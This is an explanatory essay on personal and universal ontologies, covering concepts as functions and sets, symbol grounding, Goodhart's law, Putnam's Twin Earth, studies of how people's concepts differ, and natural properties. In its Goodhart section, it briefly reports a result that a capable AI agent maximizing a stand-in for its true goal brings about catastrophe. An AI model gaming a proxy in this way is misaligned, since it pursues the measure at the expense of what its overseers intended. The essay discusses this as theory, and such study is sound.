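# Personal and universal ontologies, and the translation of concepts between agents

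## What an ontology is and how its concepts get their meaning

An ontology is the connected set of concepts that an agent or a body of knowledge uses to sort the world. A toddler who calls every four-legged animal a dog has a different ontology of animals from a zoologist's. Agents build their concepts from what they can perceive, so two agents, such as a driver and the software of a self-driving car, may divide the same scene into different things.

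An ontology that rests on one agent's perceptions in this way is a personal ontology. Philosophers and AI researchers have contrasted it with a universal ontology, whose concepts can refer to any fact about the world, whether or not anyone perceives it. How two agents' concepts relate to each other and to the world matters for old questions, such as whether two people who say "chair" mean the same thing, and for newer ones, such as whether an AI system can pursue a goal stated in human terms.

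### Three uses of one word

In philosophy, ontology is a discipline, and the word has no plural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Ontology* describes it, as a first approximation, as the study of what there is, including whether numbers exist and whether redness exists over and above red things. The discipline also studies the most general features of whatever exists and which entities a person's beliefs commit that person to. A fourth part asks what kind of question an ontological question is. For example, one could argue that seven is less than eight, so there is a number less than eight, and therefore numbers exist. Philosophers disagree about whether ontological questions can be answered that easily. Ontology in this sense is mostly about reality, not how a particular mind divides it up.

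Computer scientists borrowed the word and use it in the plural. Their best-known definition comes from *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993), which proposed a way for AI programs with different internal formats to exchange knowledge. It defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", where a conceptualization is the set of objects, concepts and relations that somebody presumes to exist in some area of interest. The conceptualization behind a planning program might include resources, events and points in time. The ontology is the document that defines these terms in logic and explains them in plain English, so that other programs and their users can work with the same vocabulary.

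Many later writers speak of a *shared* conceptualization, a word that does not occur in Gruber's definition. Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, traces it to Borst, and the now standard wording ("a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization") to Studer. Neuhaus thinks the addition was a mistake. A phone manufacturer might build an ontology of its products with help from designers, assembly planners and the people who handle recycling. Each group knows its own part in detail and very little about the others' parts. The finished ontology contains more than any of them knows, so they share no single conceptualization. The objection seems right, and it implies that, even outside engineering, a common vocabulary is poor evidence that the people who use it have the same concepts.

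Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, use the word "ontology" for something that need not be written down. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses it for the model with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. The reference entry *Ontology* on LessWrong, a web forum where alignment researchers often publish, describes an ontology as a collection of sets of possible objects. Alice and Bob can talk about chairs without trouble because the objects she groups together as chairs are very nearly the same as the ones he does.

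The word "ontology" can also describe how a whole community thinks. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, recalls that machine learning researchers used to think of an AI's goal as something a programmer sets through a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behavior. Simply giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language didn't fit that way of thinking, and people who raised the idea were often not understood.

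### Concepts as functions and as sets

The parts of an ontology are concepts. A concept, in the sense that suits both minds and machines, is a rule that takes in information and returns whether, or how strongly, something counts as a thing of a given kind. Take "equilateral triangle". The rule needs two pieces of information about a figure *x*: whether it is a triangle, and how long its sides *a*, *b* and *c* are. It can be written as a function:

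E(*x*) = yes, if *x* is a triangle and *a* = *b* = *c*; otherwise no.

"Triangle" and "length" are concepts too, with rules of their own, which is why an ontology forms a web and not a list.

The logician Gottlob Frege already thought of concepts this way in his essay "Function and Concept", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege (1848—1925)* dates to 1891. Removing the name "3" from a sentence such as "3 > 2" leaves "( ) > 2", which stands for a function that yields True for the number 3 and False for the number 1. Frege called a function of this sort a concept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* explains. Frege's concepts return only True or False, but concepts in brains and neural networks often return a degree. For example, most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin.

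Every yes-or-no rule also picks out the set of things for which it returns yes, so "equilateral triangle" can also stand for the set of all possible equilateral triangles. The set has to include possible triangles because, if the concept were only what logicians call its extension, the set of things to which the term actually applies, drawing one more equilateral triangle on a blackboard would change the concept. Fabry, Barton and Ethier (2025), in *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, explain that some information scientists avoid this problem by treating a concept as a function from possible worlds (complete ways that things might have been) to whatever falls under the concept in each world. For a concept about a whole situation, such as "there is a chair in the room", this function is equivalent to the set of possible situations in which the rule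 returns yes.

Sets are convenient because their members can be compared. Suppose there are a hundred possible rooms. Alice would say that 30 of them contain a chair, Bob would say that 32 do, and 28 rooms are in both sets. Then 66 rooms are in neither set, so the two agree about 94 rooms. They disagree about the other six, and could misunderstand each other when talking about chairs in those rooms.

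Replacing a rule with the set it picks out loses information. In plane geometry, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so a rule that compares sides and a rule that compares angles pick out the same set. But applying the rules requires different information. Someone with a protractor and no ruler can directly apply only the rule that compares angles.

Treating what people have in their heads as functions of this kind raises a more serious worry, and Fabry and colleagues report two versions of it, both from Neuhaus. The first is that no brain could hold information about every possible situation. This is not much of a difficulty, since a short rule can cover unlimited cases, as "( ) > 2" does for the numbers. The second is that many people know that birches and aspens are different kinds of tree but cannot tell them apart, so nothing they can do settles which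 trees belong in which set. In the 2018 paper, Neuhaus allows for such people by letting the function return true for some situations, false for others, and nothing for the rest. This is a fair description of how such a person will behave when faced with a birch, but it leaves open whether they nevertheless mean birches by the word.

### The symbol grounding problem

The rule for equilateral triangles calls on the rule for triangles, which calls on the rule for straight lines. This chain has to end in something the rules can work on, because if it went on forever, no rule would ever return a verdict. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) gave the classic statement of this difficulty by asking how the symbols in a formal system can have a meaning that belongs to the system and isn't just supplied by the people who read it.

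Harnad imagines someone who reads no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters they look up leads only to more characters, never to a meaning. The task is very hard for a person who already speaks another language. Codebreakers have managed comparable things with ancient scripts, drawing on a first language and a lifetime of experience. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language. He used the example to argue against the theory that the mind is nothing but a system for manipulating symbols by rule.

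The remedy that Harnad sketches starts from the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the brain keeps something like a copy of it. Copies are enough for telling two views apart, but not for recognizing a horse, because there are endlessly many of them and they shade into one another. Recognition takes a detector, usually a learned one, for those features that reliably separate horses from mules, giraffes and stones. The name "horse" attaches to what this detector picks out, and the name "stripes" attaches to the output of another. After that, words can do the work. Given the definition

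"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

a person who has never seen a zebra could identify one on first meeting it. The new word inherits its connection to the world from the words in its definition. An ontology can therefore afford a great many concepts that never touch the world directly, so long as they lead back to some that do.

An ontology's grounding is the information about the real world that its concepts can refer to directly. A person's ontology is grounded in light on the retina, vibrations in the ear, pressure on the skin and so on. A universal ontology would be grounded in all the information there is. A set of concepts that exists only in writing or in a formal language, such as a dictionary, is a floating ontology, which has no grounding until an agent interprets it.

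In the ontologies that Gruber had in mind, the logic does not fix what the terms mean. Neuhaus illustrates this with a few one-line theories. One states that nothing is both a dog and a German shepherd, another that nothing belongs to both biology and chemistry, and a third that nothing is both P and R. A program that checks logical consistency cannot distinguish them, because they differ only in their labels. An English-speaking reader can see that the statement about dogs is false and that the one about P and R is not about anything, but only because the reader already knows what the English words mean. Gruber had conceded in a footnote that it is the programmers who commit to using the terms consistently and who share their meanings.

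Floating also makes these documents useful. A field guide to birds does not depend on any one person's eyes, so thousands of people can attach its descriptions to what they see. But each person does this alone, and the guide's text is the same whether or not they all do it in the same way.

### Latent variables and representation spaces

Most concepts refer to things that an agent must infer from what it perceives. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model infers to explain its observations. For example, a doctor observes a fever and a rash, and infers an infection.

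De Blanc gives the example of an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, numbered 1 to 4 from the left. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its position is the latent variable, since positions 2 and 3 look the same. If the agent starts with no idea where it is and sees that it is at neither end, positions 2 and 3 each have a probability of one half. It then steps right. If it now sees the right end, it must have started at 3; if it still sees neither end, it started at 2 and is now at 3. A single observation could not have distinguished position 2 from position 3. The agent worked out where it was from a model with two parts, one for how each action changes the hidden position and one for what each position looks like. Much of what people have concepts for is hidden in the same way, such as a friend's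 mood or the number of apples left in a closed basket.

A neural network represents concepts with numbers. It turns each input, such as a picture, into a long list of numbers, or vector, which it uses to compute its output. That vector is the input's embedding, and the space of all such vectors is the network's representation space. Training tends to put inputs that call for similar treatment close together. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. A network might encode a picture of a horse as (3, 1), a zebra as (3, 2) and a teapot as (−1, 3). A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is 11/√130, or about 0.96, for the horse and the zebra, and 0 for the horse and the teapot. A concept can be a region of the space. The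 rule "the first number is greater than 2" includes the horse and the zebra and excludes the teapot, and like any other concept it is both a function and a set.

The numbers have meaning only within their own network. If a second network's space is the first one's rotated by a quarter turn, the horse is at (−1, 3), the zebra at (−2, 3) and the teapot at (−3, −1). The rotation preserves the angle between every two pictures, so the similarities between pictures, as measured by angle, are the same in both networks. But the second network's vector for the horse is the first network's vector for the teapot, so anyone who compared the two networks number by number would translate "horse" as "teapot".

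An agent that takes over a goal or a question from another agent has to restate it in its own concepts. These may group things differently, depend on different information, or include no counterpart to the original concepts. De Blanc imagines a machine whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, understood as the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts a quantum model of the world, which may contain no atoms. It still has its goal, but it no longer has a rule for telling when it has reached it.

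## Concepts defined over one agent's perceptions and concepts defined over the whole world

De Blanc's machine was meant to control the actual temperature of a region of the world, but it could apply its rules only to information from its sensors and its model of the world. Every agent has the same limitation. A hungry person wants an apple, not just the sight of one, but has to choose it by sight, smell and touch.

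### All the information, and the part that reaches an agent

The contrast between personal and universal ontologies took its present form on LessWrong in October 2024. Let U be all the information that describes a world, and let P_A be the tiny part of U that reaches an agent A as perception. A universal concept may use anything in U, while A's personal concepts may use only P_A. For example, a universal concept of an apple could include the cells under its skin and the tree it grew on, but a shopper's personal concept can use only some light on the retina and perhaps a scent.

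Whoever makes up a toy world knows everything about it and can apply both kinds of concept to it. No agent inside the real world could apply a universal concept to that world, and some critics conclude that the idea is of little use. Suppose three bits fully describe a toy world containing one object: whether the object is apple-shaped, whether it is red, and whether it has an apple's flesh inside. This world has eight possible states. Anna can see shape and color but not flesh, so she can have only four different perceptions. Her rule counts anything red and apple-shaped as an apple, while the universal rule requires the right shape and flesh but allows any color.

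Anna's rule sorts perceptions and the universal rule sorts states of the world, so the two have no members in common to compare. The remedy is to replace each perception with all the states that would produce it. If see(*w*) is what Anna perceives when the world is in state *w*, her concept becomes the set

{*w* : Anna's rule returns yes for see(*w*)}.

This step is called projection. Anna's concept projects to two states, one with a red apple and one with a red wax apple. The universal concept also contains two states, one with a red apple and one with a green apple. Both sets include the state with the red apple. Anna wrongly accepts the wax apple, a false positive, and wrongly rejects the green apple, a false negative.

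Anna could stop rejecting green apples by ignoring color, but she would then accept green wax apples too. No rule would let her accept red apples and reject red wax ones, because the two give her the same perception. Any concept of hers must therefore include both or neither. A real shopper could use small differences in weight and smell to tell wax from fruit, but still couldn't perceive much of what makes something an apple.

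### Accuracy, and why it depends on the surroundings

A correspondence is a pair of concepts, one personal and one universal, that tend to apply in the same cases. Correspondences let an agent act on things it cannot perceive. For example, a young animal that eats whatever tastes good will do well as long as good-tasting things are nourishing. The accuracy of a correspondence is how often its two concepts agree. Calculating it requires weighting each state of the world by its probability, because a mistake about wax apples hardly affects accuracy in a place that has none.

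Suppose a buyer for a juice factory inspects 100 objects, of which 90 are real apples and ten are wax. The buyer accepts 85 of the real apples and nine of the wax ones, so 85 of the 94 acceptances are right, or about 90%. The buyer also correctly rejects one wax apple, so the personal concept and the universal one agree about 86 of the 100 objects.

These figures overstate the buyer's ability to tell real apples from wax ones. Someone who accepted everything without looking would also be right 90% of the time. The buyer accepts 94% of real apples and 90% of wax ones, so the buyer's acceptance is very little evidence that an object is an apple. The accuracy is high mostly because wax apples happen to be rare in the buyer's surroundings.

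Now suppose the factory pays its suppliers for every apple the buyer accepts, and the suppliers bring in 300 more objects. Accuracy then depends entirely on what they bring. The table assumes that the buyer still accepts real and wax apples at the same rates as before.

| | Real apples accepted | Wax apples accepted | Acceptances that are right | Agreement on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first 100 objects | 85 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 86% |
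| 300 more, all wax | 85 of 90 | 279 of 310 | 23% | 29% |
| 300 more, in the old proportions | 340 of 360 | 36 of 40 | 90% | 86% |
| 300 more, all real | 368 of 390 | 9 of 10 | 98% | 92% |

The robustness of a correspondence is how well its accuracy holds up when someone optimizes for the personal concept, that is, works to make it apply more often. Here, the suppliers are optimizing for the buyer's acceptance. If wax is cheaper than fruit, the share of correct acceptances falls from 90% to 23%, although the buyer's rule and eyesight have not changed. In general, the share moves toward the proportion of new acceptances that are correct. Robustness therefore depends on the optimizer and the means available to it, as well as on the correspondence. The same buyer would be safe with suppliers who owned orchards and did not know how to mold wax.

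### Goodhart's law and its exceptions

The suppliers' wax apples are a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When the measure is a personal concept, optimizing for it makes it correspond less closely to the universal one.

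There are several ways for this to happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems faced by agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists four mechanisms from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The wax apples belong to the adversarial kind, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as others gaming the chosen measure. The remaining mechanisms need no cheat:

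- In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get players whose height is more remarkable than their basketball.
- In the extremal kind, optimization pushes things out of the range in which the correlation held.
- In the causal kind, changing the measure does nothing to the goal, as when someone sprays unripe apples with the scent of ripe ones.

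The law has exceptions, as the last two rows of the table suggest. It applies when satisfying only the personal concept is easier than satisfying the universal one too. If an instructor gives badges to children who can swim a length of the pool, optimizing for the badge carries little risk, because the easiest way to get across the pool is to learn to swim.

Concepts that return a degree are more vulnerable to fakes than those that return yes or no. Suppose the factory pays according to redness and shine. Growers can improve their fruit only up to a point, but a wax apple can be as red and shiny as its maker likes. Most of what the factory buys at modest scores may still be fruit, but everything with the very highest scores will be wax.

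Mathematicians have worked out when a high score should cause suspicion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the sum of the true goal G and a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ.

Optimizing means keeping only the cases in which the score M exceeds a threshold *m*, and then raising *m*. They proved that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy, which is how often it takes extreme values. Human heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy one. When the discrepancy has a heavy tail and the goal a light one, an enormous score almost always results from an enormous discrepancy.

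That proof assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption in two cases. In one, the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy does. For high thresholds, the average value of the goal among the selected cases is then approximately

(*a* + *c*)*m* / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

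where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* that of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance. If *a* is 4, *b* is 1 and the two are independent (so *c* is 0), the average is 0.8*m*. Raising the threshold keeps improving the real result, with about a fifth of the score being error. Meanwhile the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases shrinks toward zero, so the score becomes useless for telling the excellent from the slightly more excellent. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this Goodhart's law in its benign form.

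In the other case, the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Optimizing for the score then drives the goal to its minimum, which is the strong form of the law. With one choice of parameters, doubling the threshold divides the average value of the goal by four. The factory's loss in the example is milder, because it still gets its 85 apples and only pays for a lot of wax. It would face the strong form if its suppliers cut down their orchards to make room for wax workshops.

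Limiting the optimizer's capabilities also helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a stand-in for the true goal brings about a catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information. It also proves that, however little information the designers can supply, some stand-in leads to better results than the present ones if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. An imperfect concept that works well for a weak optimizer can therefore work terribly for a strong one, and testing it on the weak one won't reveal the problem.

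### Memory, the edge of perception and Twin Earth

The definition of a personal concept depends on which perceptions P_A includes. Someone sees five apples in a basket, goes out, and comes back to find three on the table. They conclude that two are left in the basket, which they can't see into. If P_A covers only what the person perceives at that moment, "two apples in the basket" is not a concept over P_A. Letting P_A include everything the person has ever perceived fixes this. The conclusion then rests on the earlier sight of five apples, the present sight of three, and an assumption that nobody has eaten any. P_A also then includes what other people have told the person, as sounds or marks the person once perceived.

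A drawback of this repair is that two people with identical histories could disagree about the basket because one of them has forgotten the five apples. A personal concept is therefore a rule belonging to an agent in a particular condition, and it can change when the agent forgets something or learns to reason better.

It's also unclear where perception begins. One answer is to put the boundary anywhere that separates the agent's internal processing from the rest of the world, so that every outside influence has to cross it. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket. Several boundaries usually qualify. A self-driving car's perception could begin at the camera's lens, at the raw pixels, or at the output of the software that cleans up the image. If this software makes a plastic bag look like a dog, the error lies in the car's concept of a dog when perception begins at the pixels,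 but in the evidence when perception begins after the software. The car brakes for the bag in either case, so the choice of boundary affects where one would look for the fault but not how accurate the correspondence is.

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a thought experiment that raises a deeper problem. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for the liquid in its rivers and taps. This liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and English speakers there call it "water", but it has a long and complicated chemical formula that Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man on Earth could have had a double on Twin Earth with all the same perceptions, thoughts and feelings. (Human bodies contain water, so the doubles could not be physically identical, but an example with some other substance would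 avoid this.) Putnam concluded that the man on Earth still referred to H₂O and his double to XYZ, so what goes on inside people does not settle what their words refer to.

The two men have the same personal concept, since they apply the same rule to the same perceptions. Projected into the space of possible worlds, it includes both liquids. On Earth it corresponds equally well to two universal concepts, "H₂O" and "H₂O or XYZ", because there is no XYZ there, so we can't choose between them by accuracy. If someone brought XYZ to Earth, the personal concept would stop corresponding to "H₂O" but would still correspond to "H₂O or XYZ". Choosing the more robust correspondence would therefore give us "H₂O or XYZ", but if Putnam is right, the man on Earth meant H₂O all along. The most robust correspondence of all would be with "whatever makes this man think that there is water", which is certainly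 not what he meant.

So even a perfect correspondence may not capture what an agent means. Definitions of an AI's alignment with a person that distinguish personal from universal ontologies therefore also require a faithful translation. Putnam's conclusion can be disputed, because not every word works as "water" does in the story. "Jade" covers two minerals with different compositions, and one could argue that "water" in 1750 likewise covered any liquid that behaves like water. That would change which universal concept is the right one, but something other than the man's perceptions would still have to make it right, perhaps his intention to talk about whatever is in the rivers around him.

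*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) avoids part of the difficulty by separating a concept from a person's private understanding of it. That understanding can guide what the person does even when it is incomplete or mistaken. Researchers can measure how similar two people's private understandings of "water" are without settling what fixes the word's reference.

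### How far people's concepts differ

The best-known measurement comes from Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians as a target. Each person then answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing.

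The team then sorted the people who had received the same target into clusters with similar answers. The method favored a small number of clusters and allowed for the 12% of answers that people changed, so that carelessness alone would not count as a different concept. It found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate the number of clusters in the population at large, the team used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, and got up to about 50. The chance that two random people belonged to the same cluster was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. Celeste Kidd, a member of the team, gave Scientific American a lower figure of about 12% for penguins. Kidd added that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one.

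People did not notice these differences. On each question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two thirds over most of the range of actual agreement. Even participants whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or politicians, and found similar numbers of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that such a division could come from different ideas about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

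A concept, in the sense of a rule for what counts as a thing of a given kind, is narrower than what these experiments measured. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still pick out the same birds as penguins. The percentages therefore don't show how often people would disagree about what is in front of them. Marti and colleagues review older work on that question, which suggests less disagreement. The linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, but disagree mainly about atypical vessels.

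The finer differences can still hinder communication. Lupyan's group used the same kind of similarity question and found that some people give more weight than others to biological kinship when comparing animals. These people also tended to compare artifacts by their formal categories. In a task where one person describes an item and another has to find it, pairs with different tendencies were less likely to succeed.

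Definitions are another source of evidence. Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts in 100 to 150 characters each, used a language model to turn each definition into an embedding, and compared people's definitions of the same thing by cosine similarity. The average similarity between two people's definitions of "plant" was about 0.57, slightly lower than the average between a definition of "rose" and one of "flower" (0.60). Definitions of "plant" were no more alike than those of "clothing" or "game", although one might expect people's concepts of natural things to be more similar. Most participants were not native speakers of English, which probably accounts for some of the variation.

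The same study gives a reason not to make too much of differences in wording. Participants' definitions were quite different, but the differences helped very little in predicting which of two descriptions a person would choose as closer to their own idea of a thing (for a plant, an oak in a forest or an orchid in a pot). Predictions based on the person's own definition were right 63% of the time, compared with 61% for predictions based on someone else's definition and 50% for guessing.

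Researchers disagree on whether people differ more about abstract concepts, such as "justice", than about things they can see and handle, such as a hammer. Wang and Bi's *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (2021), which compared ratings and brain activity for 90 words in 20 adults, reported that differences grow as words become more abstract. Durstewitz's follow-up, *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), found the same tendency in word associations for 7,619 concepts, but it was slight, with a correlation of 0.17 between how concrete a concept is and how widely people share it. *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* (Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite for brain activity, with differences between people shrinking as concepts become more abstract.

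People also agree a good deal. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* reports ratings of 207 basic concepts on 13 dimensions by 253 speakers of eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A pattern common to all participants accounted for 66% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between languages for only 4%. The remaining 30% includes differences between individuals and noise. The ratings place each concept on a few broad scales, whereas the questions about finches and penguins called for close comparisons, which probably explains why people appear more alike in the ratings.

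A few experiments come closer to measuring the rule itself. In *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues (2026) estimated the percentage at which individual people begin to accept the word "most". Logicians usually treat "most" and "more than half" as equivalent, but people tend to set a higher threshold for "most" and differ more over where it lies. The team also reanalyzed the answers of 63 people who had judged sentences with such words on two occasions, two weeks apart. An earlier analysis had concluded that each person's thresholds were stable. The new one found overwhelming evidence that they had moved, although the order of each person's thresholds, from lowest to highest, had stayed the same. An estimate of what another person counts as "most" might therefore be out of date after two weeks.

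## Three things a universal ontology could be

People's concepts differ and can shift within two weeks, so it would help to compare them all with one ontology that belongs to nobody in particular. Writers who speak of a universal ontology have had three different things in mind. One is an ontology whose concepts may use any fact about the world. Another is a vocabulary that a community writes down and agrees to use. The third is a privileged way of dividing the world into kinds, which would be right even if nobody had thought of it. Someone can accept one of these ideas and reject the other two.

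### Every fact and every set

Ihrig's *Clarifying Alignment Fundamentals Through the Lens of Ontology* (2024), the LessWrong post that contrasted personal with universal ontologies, allows for many universal concepts of an apple. All of them exclude wax apples, but they can differ on whether they include crab apples and apple cores. Someone could know every fact about a core and still wonder whether to call it an apple.

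The number of candidates is enormous. If any set of possible states counts as a concept, a world with *n* states has 2ⁿ concepts, because each state can be in the set or out of it. Anna's toy world of shape, color and flesh had eight states, so it had 2⁸ = 256 concepts. With twenty bits instead of three, there are about a million states, and the number of concepts has more than 315,000 digits.

Full information does not determine which of these concepts matter. It determines which state the world is in, and so which concepts apply, but exactly 128 of the 256 concepts apply in every state of Anna's world. Counting the concepts that two states share does not identify them either, because for any two states, 64 concepts include both, 64 include neither, and 128 include just one. A red apple therefore shares as many concepts with a green apple as with something that is neither apple-shaped, nor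 red, nor fleshy.

Preferring concepts with short rules favors different concepts depending on the vocabulary one starts with, and the facts about the world don't determine that vocabulary. With the original three bits, "red" depends on one bit, while most of the 256 concepts depend on all three. Suppose someone replaces the color bit with a "match" bit, which is yes when the object is either both red and fleshy or neither. No information is lost, since color can be worked out from the match and flesh bits. But now "red" takes two bits, and "match", which groups red apples with green wax ones, takes only one.

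The LessWrong entry on ontology notes that Alice and Bob understand each other easily only if their ontologies are sparse rather than full of astronomically many overlapping sets. Suppose Alice shows Bob two states of the toy world and calls both of them "apple". Sixty-four concepts include both states, and each of the other six states belongs to exactly 32 of those concepts. If Bob considers all 64 equally likely, he has learned nothing about whether Alice would call any of the other six states "apple". People do learn words from a few examples, so they must favor some sets over others.

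### A standard that nobody can consult

A commenter on Ihrig's post objected that a universal ontology isn't very useful to us, since we can't access it. People can still judge that some things are true and that some ways of finding out are better than others. The commenter thought it more promising to study how people do this when neither the human nor the AI knows the answer.

Ihrig agreed that nobody can use a universal ontology of the world they live in, but replied that it provides a theoretical standard. A method of finding the truth succeeds if its verdicts match the universal concept, whether or not anyone can check. Engineers cannot check in advance that a bridge will stand for 50 years, so they test the design in a model, where they can see the result, and rely on the model being accurate enough.

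The reader offered two harder cases, ethics and predicting human society 10,000 years from now. Teams in the Ethics Bowl competition answer questions such as how to weigh the needs of different groups of scientists who want the same ancient Roman lead, and the judges have no answer key. Ihrig answered that in such cases people compare a method with their own model of the world, and that this can go wrong in two ways. The conditions in which people learned to forecast may not resemble the distant future, and people may rate a method poorly even though it would have done well in the conditions they know.

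The reply partly succeeds, because a standard can be useful even if nobody can consult it. Suppose two inspectors sort the same 100 objects into apples and non-apples, and disagree about 12. One of them must be wrong about each of those 12, so at least one inspector has made six or more mistakes. We can infer this without knowing which objects are apples, but the inference makes sense only if each object is or isn't an apple regardless of what the inspectors think.

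The same example shows the limits of the reply. The inspectors may agree about the other 88 objects because the same wax fools them both, so the standard can expose a bad method but can't certify a good one. The inference also assumes that both inspectors are trying to apply the same universal concept. If one means to include crab apples and the other doesn't, they can disagree without either making a mistake, so someone has to choose the concept before the standard can be used. Ethics is harder still, as Ihrig partly conceded, because missing information is not the main difficulty. Two people could know the whole history of the lead and everything it is good for, and still disagree about who should have it.

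### Natural properties

Perhaps the world itself favors some sets over others. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) gives the best-known account of how it could. Lewis counts any class of possible things as a property, however miscellaneous. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including merely possible ones. Properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints — and everywhere else as well." Lewis used these abundant properties to supply what words stand for, such as "humility" in "Humility is a virtue." But they cannot explain why two things resemble each other, because any two things share infinitely many of them.

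Lewis therefore proposed that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Likewise, being green is more natural than being "grue", which means either green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before it. Those who believe in naturalness hold that these comparisons would be true even if intelligent life had never existed.

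On Lewis's account, some properties are perfectly natural, and it is largely up to physics to find out which. Any other property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This would rule out the trick with the match bit, because the world would determine which vocabulary to start from. But the account may not make green more natural than grue. The philosopher Theodore Sider pointed out that both might need infinitely long definitions, and so be equally natural.

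Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) nevertheless defends the general idea, and illustrates it with a universe full of fluid, red in one half and blue in the other. Its inhabitants have no words for red and blue. Instead, they divide their universe along a diagonal plane and call everything on one side "bred" and everything on the other "rue". Their beliefs are true, since the bred regions really are bred, but Sider thinks they are still missing something because those beliefs do not match the structure of their world. If he is right, an agent could know many truths and still have the wrong concepts.

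### The view that no division is privileged

Skeptics think that naturalness is a projection of human interests onto the world. Nelson Goodman wrote in 1978 that there is no "ready-made world". Sider (2013) explains in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World* that, on that view, physicists would not be wrong to replace "charge" and "mass" with cooked-up words.

Rudolf Carnap had given a systematic version of the skeptical view in 1950. He held that questions about what exists have answers only within a framework, which is a language together with rules for using it. Within the framework of arithmetic, the answer to "Is there a prime number between 8 and 12?" is yes, because 11 is prime. Someone who then asks whether there are *really* any numbers is asking a question outside the framework. According to Carnap, the only sensible question of that kind is whether to adopt the framework, a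 choice that is neither true nor false and depends on how useful the framework is.

Eli Hirsch's doctrine of quantifier variance applies a similar thought to the words "there is", which logicians call a quantifier. Suppose, in an example similar to one of Hilary Putnam's, that a world contains three particles. A person who counts only particles finds three objects, while a person who thinks that any particles together make up a further object finds 2³ − 1 = 7. The two can translate each other's statements. When the second says that there is an object made of particles *a* and *b*, the first can take this to mean that *a* and *b* both exist. Hirsch concludes that "there is" has several possible meanings, none of which describes the world best. Philosophers who argue about whether tables exist in addition to their particles may each be speaking truly in their own language.

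Sider accepts that some disputes are like this. Whether the pope is a bachelor depends on whether "bachelor" means any unmarried man or only one who is eligible to marry, and neither meaning picks out a better-unified group. But suppose a community uses "lithium" as chemists do, except that its word does not apply to the lithium in one region of Mars. When these people say that the region contains no lithium, they speak truly in their own language, but they are still separating things that are alike. So two languages can both be used to speak truly without being equally good.

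For Sider, the dispute about tables is real if "there is" matches the structure of the world. Sider's earlier paper *Ontological Realism* argues that it does, on the grounds that every serious theory, from physics to folk wisdom, uses quantifiers. One difficulty is that the logician W. V. Quine devised a notation that can express the same claims without them. Sider also argues that denying that the world has a certain structure is itself a claim about the world, so skeptics cannot avoid metaphysics.

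The lithium example is a good argument against the view that all divisions are equally good. A chemist who used the odd word instead of "lithium" would have to add an exception for Mars to every law about lithium. The example is less effective against a skeptic who grants this but says that "lithium" is a better word only for creatures who want to predict things. Sider's view requires "lithium" to be better even if no such creatures existed, and the example does not establish that.

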